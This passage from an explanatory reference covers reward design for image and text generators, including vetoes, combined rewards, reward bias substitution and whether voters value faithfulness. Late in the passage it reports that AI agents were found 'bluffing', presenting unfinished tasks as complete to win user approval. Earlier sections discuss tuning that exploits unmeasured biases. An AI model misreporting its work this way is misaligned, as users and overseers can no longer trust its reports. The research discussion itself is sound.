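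The constraint questions also repeat some of the faithfulness questions. For the MaurzTV logo, four of the five constraint questions cover the name, round shape, plain background and logo style, which are already on the faithfulness checklist. Only the fifth, on whether the image is free of unrequested objects and decoration, is new. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving faithfulness extra weight on strict prompts, and the study doesn't separate this from the effect of checking for unrequested additions.

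### A veto for known faults

After finding garbled text and unwanted photorealism in the first trained model, the team added a detector for each. The text detector checks every image. The photorealism detector runs only when the prompt names a non-photographic style, and it compares the new image with one from the base model.

If a detector finds a fault, the preference value becomes

min(z_pref, 0)

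A faulty image therefore gains nothing from its appeal, but a negative preference value stays negative. In the earlier example, garbled text on a strict prompt would lower the total from 0.4 to −1.1. An image without faults receives no bonus, because a bonus could reward a dull image just for containing no lettering.

Finally, the team averaged the model trained without the veto and the one trained with it:

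Δθ = ½Δθ₁ + ½Δθ₂

Each Δθ is the change that training made to the base model's weights. The result is a single generator that needs no further training.

The table gives win rates for FLUX.2-dev against its base model, with either the Arena reward or PickScore as the preference score.

| Version | Arena, Gemini judge | Arena, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
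| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| Constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| Constraints on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Strict constraints and veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Veto regardless of requested style | 0.559 | 0.500 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| Average of two stages of the veto run | 0.644 | 0.547 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
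| Average of runs with and without veto | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.025 either side of these figures. Applying constraints only to strict prompts improved all four results over applying them everywhere, although one gain was negligible. The overall value of the constraint reward is less clear. With Arena's preference score, it added 5.3 points under Gemini and 0.4 under GPT-5.4 compared with using preference and faithfulness alone. With PickScore, it added 0.4 and 7.4, so where it helped depended on the judge.

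The veto didn't improve the overall win rate, but it was much better than adding the detectors as another reward. The veto run won more often because of faithfulness or clean text, while the run without it was stronger on composition and style. Averaging the two runs produced the best result in every column.

This doesn't establish that the averaged models need different rewards. The averaged models in the comparison were two stages of one training run, which probably resemble each other more than separate runs do. Averaging two independent runs with the same reward would show whether the difference in rewards matters. With only one random seed per version, chance could also explain some of the differences.

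Gemini models also generated the checklists, classified the prompts and expanded them before generation, which makes Gemini a less independent judge. GPT-5.4 also rated the final version above the base model, though by less when training used the Arena reward. On 791 prompts from a public benchmark, which the team hadn't used to choose among versions, the averaged model had a win rate of 0.601 with Gemini as judge. The constraint reward added less than one point on this benchmark, perhaps because the prompts were simpler.

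### Results on a second generator and with less data

The recipe also worked on Ideogram-4, with an extra reward for rendering requested text. The team didn't use the veto or averaging because they found no clear faults for detectors to target.

| Version of Ideogram-4 | Arena, Gemini judge | Arena, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.401 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.451 |
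| With constraints on strict prompts | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

Constraints improved every result, but the judges' ratings of the unconstrained version differed widely. With the Arena reward, Gemini rated that version clearly worse than the base model, while GPT-5.4 rated it clearly better. Arena users' votes also favoured the fully trained versions of both generators.

More human votes made the preference reward more useful. The FLUX.2 recipe with gated constraints reached a win rate of 0.537 with a reward model fitted to 10,000 pairs, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set. Votes that can damage faithfulness when used alone are therefore still useful when other rewards limit their influence.

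Ban and colleagues work for Arena's operator, which has an interest in showing that its votes are good training data. Their argument depends less on private data because they also report results with PickScore, which anyone can use. They also trained a version on 1,000 prompts selected for public release. With PickScore and averaging, it had a win rate of 0.615, close to the 0.626 from the full set, so other researchers could test the method at modest scale.

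### Separate rewards for text

Developers of language models have used separate scores for several years. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, also from 2023, contains separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, predicts many such ratings and weights them according to the prompt. A developer can see from these ratings whether an answer scored well because it was correct or merely long, but still has to choose how much each quality should count.

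Recent rubric rewards use criteria written for each task. *Decomposer* (2026) describes two examples, Rubrics as Rewards and RLCF, that split a task into yes/no items for a language model to judge. It reports that they give a more stable training signal than a single preference score on tasks whose answers a program can't check. These items can cover qualities that the verifiable constraints in IFBench can't, such as whether an explanation addresses the user's question.

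Some methods learn their criteria from preference data. According to Ban and colleagues, OpenRubrics compares preferred and rejected answers to write a rubric, and AutoRule has a language model reason about such pairs and extract rules. This can make a vague preference easier to inspect. But if people chose the longer answer because it looked thorough, the method could make that bias a criterion. Writing a rubric from the prompt alone avoids that source of bias, though the model writing it may have its own biases.

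*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) limits what appeal can earn. Its training combines rubrics, verifiable instructions, mathematics and a general preference score. If the rubric score falls below 0.5, the preference reward becomes

min(r_rubric, r_pref)

An answer with a rubric score of 0.3 and a preference score of 0.9 therefore receives only 0.3 for preference. With a rubric score of 0.6, it would receive the full 0.9. Similarly, on instruction-following tasks, an answer can receive the length reward only if it satisfies the instruction's constraints.

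Multiplying scores can also prevent trade-offs, but only when a failed requirement scores zero. *ToolRLA* (2026) uses this approach for agents that call software tools. Choosing the wrong tool reduces the correctness score to zero, however good the other details are. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them improved the study's main measure of tool use by seven percentage points.

Appeal affects the score more when an output fails only some of the requirements. In the first example, multiplying appeal by the share of requirements met gives image A a score of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 and image B a score of 1 × 1 = 1, so the prettier but less faithful image still scores higher.

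*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) uses a separate pass/fail reward for each constraint in prompts with five to thirteen verifiable constraints. Training assigns each reward to the parts of the answer that affect it, so it needn't discourage an otherwise good paragraph because a keyword is missing. According to the paper, most competing methods instead adjust the weights of the rewards when combining them. That is difficult for instruction following, because each prompt has different constraints.

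### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Separate scores let developers target a particular fault, but tuning may then exploit something they didn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their May 2026 experiment with a small Llama model, the length penalty grew with the number of tokens:

corrected reward = r − λ · tokens/100

They repeated the training with four random seeds for each value of λ. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

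| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The model's stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages cautious qualifications, which reward models already tend to score too low.

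A correction can also appear to work because of how researchers measure it. The team re-examined a published method for making reward scores independent of length. Across a mixed set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of those four, the new bias was stronger than the original one.

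Correcting one bias may worsen another if the two are linked. Among 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophancy. In the Llama experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to user pressure.

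Tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect such problems. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four base models for which every such test gives identical results. After tuning on the same corrected reward, one improves cleanly, one improves but develops another bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one without improving, and one gets worse because the correction removed too much. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, since tuning changes the answers a model gives.

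The image detectors carry the same risk, since preventing garbled text and unwanted photorealism could make some other attractive fault more common. The veto carries less of this risk than a bonus for passing the detectors, because it creates no new way to earn reward, but training still rewards appealing features that neither detector covers. To find such a fault, developers would need to audit images from the newly trained generator for more than the two faults they set out to remove.

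## How to tell whether users value faithfulness

Suppose a parent asks for a picture of a birthday cake with five candles, to use on a party invitation. One generator returns a beautifully lit cake with four candles, and another returns a plainer cake with five. The parent votes for the first picture. That vote has at least four possible explanations, and a reward model learns the same thing from each of them. But they call for different responses from a developer:

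| Explanation | What happens if someone points out the missing candle | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention: the parent didn't count the candles | The parent may switch to the other picture | Check for omissions that users miss |
| Indifference: the parent saw four candles and didn't mind | Nothing changes | Give that requirement less weight |
| Trade-off: the parent wanted five but liked the rest of the picture more | The parent keeps the picture but would gladly add a candle | Improve faithfulness without losing appeal |
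| Regret: the parent is happy now but won't be at the party, when the child counts the candles | The parent may keep the picture at first and want to change it later | Ask again after the picture has been in use |

The explanations can overlap, since a parent who didn't count the candles may also regret the choice later.

### Arena ranks and checklist scores

Comparing rankings is one way to look for a link between votes and faithfulness. In their June study, Ban and colleagues scored 11 leading image generators on Arena-T2I Hard, their set of 310 demanding prompts, and compared the results with the generators' Arena ranks. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena but fourth of the 11 on faithfulness. They conclude that high Arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness".

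The full table shows a closer relationship than that:

| Generator | Share of checks passed | Place on checklist | Arena rank | Place on Arena among the 11 | Squared difference in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 4 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 2.25 |
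| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 5.5 | 14 | 4 | 2.25 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 7 | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 8 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 9 | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 11 | 42 | 11 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 76.5. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is therefore

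ρ = 1 − 6 × 76.5 / (11 × (11² − 1)) ≈ 0.65

Arena rank is a moderately good guide to faithfulness in this group. Recraft V4 accounts for nearly half of the total, and without it the correlation is 0.79. The estimate is rough because there are so few generators, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The data can't establish that the relationship is strong, but they also don't support the claim that arena ranks "fail to predict" faithfulness.

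Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Those in Arena-T2I Hard are on average about four times as long as the ordinary Arena prompts used for training. On two older benchmarks with simpler prompts, DPG-Bench and DSG, Recraft V4 ranked only sixth and eighth. The model may be unusually good at long prompts that Arena's voters seldom write.

The size of the correlation between the two rankings would not show what voters care about either. Stronger generators tend to be better at everything, so the rankings could agree even if voters looked only at appeal. Voters who cared a great deal about faithfulness could still miss most of the failures. One Arena-T2I Hard prompt describes a woman with two pupils in each eye, a particular tattoo, a silver cross in her left ear and dozens of other details. Gemini 3 Pro Image, the most faithful generator in the test, failed about 17 of the 74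 checks. A voter who spent five seconds on each check would need about 12 minutes to compare two such images.

### Votes on generators tuned for both qualities

If people prefer a generator after training has made it more faithful, that is some evidence that they value faithfulness. Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 human votes comparing a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on both the checklist and PickScore with six alternatives. The combined version won 64.1% of all votes. Against the version trained on PickScore alone, it won 154 of 274 votes (56.2%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 62%, so the preference is probably real but may be very small.

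The table sets the human votes beside Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on each quality. All percentages are wins for the combined version.

| Opponent | Human votes | Human preference | Gemini, faithfulness | Gemini, aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 760 | 55.9% | – | – |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 72.4% | 59.7% |
| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 86.2% | 77.2% |
| DreamSync | 211 | 64.9% | 63.7% | 74.2% |
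| Four preference rewards | 242 | 70.2% | 80.5% | 71.9% |
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 81.1% | 77.5% |

The combined version both looked better and followed prompts more closely, so appeal alone could explain why people chose it. The PickScore comparison is weak evidence for this. Gemini's verdicts showed a large difference in faithfulness and a modest one in aesthetics, and the human result was much closer to the aesthetic one. But the other rows show no consistent pattern, and Gemini's faithfulness verdicts are uncertain because the team had to infer many of them from the model's written reasons.

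The voters also hadn't written the prompts, so they had no stake in whether a particular detail appeared. They had to choose one image even if they had no preference.

In the live Arena, people judge images made from their own prompts. In October, Ban and colleagues reported that FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1132.8 to 1190.3 after training on preference, faithfulness and constraints. The averaged version, which also drew on a run with the veto, reached 1202.1, a 69-point lead over the base model that corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1223.5, a win rate of about 53% over its base model. The margins of error for the tuned models are around 13 points, so FLUX.2 clearly improved, but Ideogram-4's gain is less certain.

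These gains can't be credited to faithfulness alone, because the team added several rewards at once, including a preference reward. If the versions on Arena used the team's own reward model, as its best versions did, they had been trained to win Arena votes, the same measure then used to evaluate them. The averaging may have helped too.

The team also used an AI judge to sort the first-stage FLUX.2 model's wins over its base model by their main reason. Composition accounted for 65%, style for 16% and faithfulness for 9%. Arena's voters may have had other reasons, but a generator can evidently win many comparisons mainly for qualities other than faithfulness.

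To isolate the effect of faithfulness, Arena could compare two versions of the same generator, one trained on the preference reward alone and one with the checklist added. The version trained with the checklist might still win votes because its objects are clearer and better drawn. The result could be attributed to faithfulness only if voters saw images that were similarly appealing but differed in what they omitted.

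### Separate questions about quality and prompt match

Voters can also judge each quality separately. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) built a site that shows a prompt and up to four images from each of two generators. Visitors vote on image quality, on how well the images match the prompt, and on bias in how the images portray gender and ethnicity. The site collected 459 comparisons in one month, each with a vote on all three.

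The table shows the resulting ratings for quality and prompt match. The last column comes from Artificial Analysis, a separate site where people give an overall preference.

| Generator | Quality | Prompt match | Overall preference on the other site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1176 | 1004 | 1108 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1042 | 974 | 1105 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 971 | 1028 | 992 |
| Playground v2.5 | 943 | 973 | 1047 |
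| DALL-E 3 | 868 | 1021 | 1026 |

FLUX.1-dev came first on quality and third on prompt match, while DALL-E 3 came last on quality and second on prompt match. So people don't just repeat their first answer when asked a different question. The order on the other site has a rank correlation of 0.7 with the quality ranking and −0.6 with the prompt-match ranking, as one would expect if overall votes mostly reflected looks.

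But these are only five generators, and the two sites used different prompts. The prompt-match ratings also span 55 points, compared with 308 for quality. Most generators had fewer than 200 comparisons, so a rating could easily be off by 50 points, and the order on prompt match could be largely due to chance.

The range is narrow partly because the prompts are simple. A typical one asks for "a photo of the face of an accountant", which leaves a generator little to get wrong. Even so, the votes showed a plausible difference between languages, with DALL-E 3 scoring 1113 for prompt match on German prompts but 922 on English ones. Klassert and colleagues attribute its strength in German to a feature that rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English.

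Their site didn't ask for an overall vote, so we can't tell from the data how much each quality contributes to that vote. A better test would use demanding prompts and ask for the overall vote before asking about missing objects, because those questions would draw attention to omissions that voters might have overlooked.

### Citations and facts that voters rarely check

Text answers give a clearer example of a fault that takes effort to see. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that search the web and cite the pages they use. The researchers collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 and estimated how strongly features of an answer were associated with winning, as in style control.

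Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the team had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.285, and the number of irrelevant ones 0.273. An answer one unit ahead on either measure would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer.

Voters may therefore reward answers that look well sourced without checking the sources. That is the most natural explanation, but the votes don't show whether people opened the links. The result is also correlational, so answers with more irrelevant citations may have been better in some other way. Users' votes do depend on what they asked for, however. In the same dataset, the weight on length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact, where a long answer is less useful.

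In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional leaderboard that checks facts on voters' behalf. It samples comparisons, breaks each answer into separate claims and keeps the ones that can be checked on the web. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a true claim as one supported by verifiable information from credible internet sources. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a larger lead counts as a stronger win.

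Arena fits a single set of ratings to both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) · loss on human votes + w · loss on factuality

along with a small technical penalty. At w = 0, only the votes count, and at w = 1 only factuality does. The default is 0.25.

The analysis covered more than two million claims. About 87% of claims in ordinary chats and 89% of those in search answers were true. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference. As with the image rankings, users may still care about errors. Errors are slow and difficult for people to check, which is why Arena introduced the measure.

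Arena chose the 25% weight itself, so the adjustment doesn't measure how much users value accuracy. A developer could learn more about that by showing users, before they vote, which claims failed.

Factuality also differs from faithfulness, because an answer can contain only true claims and still ignore the question. Under Arena's rules, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. Arena relies on human votes to penalise accurate but unhelpful answers. The leaderboard covers text and search, but a similar one for images could replace the claims with a checklist for each prompt.

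### Votes by the person who wrote the prompt

People who did not write a prompt may treat a passing phrase in it as a firm requirement, or miss the purpose of the request. Comparing their votes with the writers' votes could therefore help to distinguish users who do not care about faithfulness from users who do not notice when an output departs from the prompt.

Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the search comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In Kirstain and colleagues' study of images, outsiders predicted users' choices about as well.

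Inconsistent choices could produce agreement at that level even if outsiders understood the users. Suppose each pair has one answer that both groups tend to prefer, and each person picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. A user and an expert would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, even with identical tastes. To separate this inconsistency from real disagreement, researchers would need users to judge some pairs twice.

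People don't necessarily check an answer carefully just because they wrote the prompt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) collects votes during people's own chats, and users have a reason to choose well because the winning answer becomes part of the conversation. Yet answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

Answers that took longer to load also did better. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured differences between answers could explain the pattern. If the wait itself influences votes, then even people who vote on answers to their own prompts are influenced by something few of them would say they want.

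A more useful comparison would show prompt authors and outsiders the same pairs of outputs and estimate how much weight each group gives to missing requirements. If authors give an omission less weight than outsiders do, even after someone points it out, it probably matters little to them, and a checklist that counts it as a full failure would overstate the harm.

### What people do with the result

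What users do next may say more than a vote, because it costs them time or effort. But each action has more than one possible meaning:

| What the user does | What it may show | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again for the fifth candle | The user noticed the omission and minded | Asking again costs almost nothing |
| Adds the candle in an editing program | The omission was worth fixing | The user liked the rest enough to keep it |
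| Downloads the picture | It was good enough to use | The user hasn't noticed the omission yet |
| Returns to the same generator | Its pictures proved useful | The user enjoys making pictures |

Specific requests and edits are the most informative evidence, because they show which item is missing. The number of follow-up prompts is ambiguous, since people also keep prompting when a good first picture gives them new ideas.

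Arena has begun to rank AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, by signals of this kind instead of pairwise votes. The first version, released in June 2026, recorded whether users approved the finished task, praised it more than they complained, and accepted the agent's attempts to correct a mistake. It also used two signals based on the agents' technical errors. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, about 10% of them involving images or video, and downloaded more than 50,000 files.

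Arena assigns the main model in each session at random. It estimates a model's effect by comparing the average outcome in that model's sessions with the average across models. Random assignment prevents a model from looking better just because it received easier tasks. But it doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because models also differ in other ways.

Signals from users can also have the same weakness as votes. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task unfinished and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the result, so the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. Accepted corrections avoid part of this problem because they start with a fault the user found, but they don't cover faults that nobody noticed.

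Since 26 October 2026, Arena has also counted image comparisons made during agent sessions in its image leaderboard, where viewers can filter for them. Researchers could use these comparisons to test whether people choose differently when they need a picture for a larger task. They would have to compare similar prompts, since people may ask agents for different kinds of images.

### Why frequent use can mislead

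Even repeated use of a product doesn't prove that people are glad they used it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants a refill, but the guest may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

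They model a person as having two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the next item, such as another video. System 2 thinks ahead and judges whether the visit is worthwhile. After each item, system 1 takes over with probability p, and the user automatically continues. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

System 2 gets an average value of v̄ from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants another with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. On average, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items that system 2 values, and then another p/(1 − p) because of system 1. The net value of a visit is therefore

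v̄/(1 − q) − W · [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

The table shows what happens when v̄ = 2 and W = 1:

| p, the pull of system 1 | q, system 2's wish to continue | Average items per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |

Starting from the second row, a platform can lengthen visits in two ways. It can make its content harder to resist, which leaves the user worse off (third row), or make it worth more of the user's time, which leaves the user better off (last row). In the fourth row, the user stays away because system 2 predicts that a visit would be a net loss. A platform that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

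Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy. It harms them anyway because it misreads their behaviour.

Their model concerns streams of content, so applying it to image generators requires some caution. A user may vote for a dramatic picture on an immediate reaction, while the missing candle matters only when the invitation goes out. Similarly, someone may enjoy an evening of generating pictures but end up with none they can use. A developer who counted votes or images would record both as successes.

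Under the theory, a considered choice could still favour the more pleasing picture over the more faithful one. The parent may decide on reflection that the beautiful cake was the right choice. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, but immediate pleasure can be a good reason to choose a picture, especially one that is only for fun. They recommend adding other data to records of behaviour. For image generators, this could include asking people about their pictures after they have used them.

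### A choice experiment

The following design is a proposal from this reference, not a published study. It would vary appeal and faithfulness independently, then test whether voters choose differently when they know which parts of the instruction an output missed.

Participants would write prompts for pictures they intend to use. For each prompt, the researchers would make several versions of one image, removing some requested items and separately changing the lighting or finish. Other people would rate the appeal of each version without seeing the prompt. Human checkers would record the share of requirements that it meets. The participants would then choose between pairs, and the researchers would fit

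P(A beats B) = σ(α · Δappeal + β · Δfaithfulness)

Here Δappeal is A's lead in appeal, and Δfaithfulness is its lead in the share of requirements met. The weights α and β measure how strongly each difference affects the choice.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see a short list of what each image leaves out. In the example at the start of this reference, where α was 1 and β was 2, the prettier image had a one-point lead in appeal but met one fewer of the four requirements, and it won 62% of votes. If the list raised β to 5, the prettier image's share would fall to σ(1 − 5 × 0.25) ≈ 44%, and inattention would explain why it had been winning.

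The researchers should compare β/α between the two groups, because β alone could rise just from the list making people choose more consistently. If both weights doubled, to 2 and 4, the prettier image would win 73% of votes, more than before, even though β had risen. A higher ratio among those who saw the list would mean that faithfulness counted for more relative to appeal once people knew about the omissions.

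Seeing a list of omissions can also lead people to think that omissions ought to matter. To limit this effect, the researchers could give the other half an equally long list of neutral facts, such as the main colours in each image. Editing can leave traces too, so the researchers should edit every version to a similar extent, including those that keep all the requested items.

The informed group would also help researchers tell whether users don't care about omissions or accept them in exchange for a more attractive image. If its members chose the more faithful image only about half the time when the two were equally attractive, the omissions didn't matter to them. If they usually chose the more faithful image in those pairs but chose the less faithful one when it was more attractive, they minded the omissions but cared more about attractiveness. An average can hide large differences between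 people and between prompts, so the researchers should also estimate the weights separately for strict and open prompts.

About 120 independent votes on such pairs in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 62% to 44% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall of only five points with the same probability would take about 1,500 votes in each half. Votes from the same person aren't independent, so the real study would need more.

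To measure regret, the researchers would give participants the pictures they had chosen and offer a free exchange after they had used them. Some people would switch for no particular reason, so the researchers should compare how often people switch in each direction. If 20% of those who chose the prettier picture exchanged it for the more faithful one, and only 8% of those who chose the more faithful picture did the reverse, using the pictures would have changed some people's minds in favour of faithfulness. The researchers should again calculate separate rates for participants who had seen the list and those who hadn't. People who knew about the omission when they chose and still exchanged the picture had misjudged how much it would matter to them.
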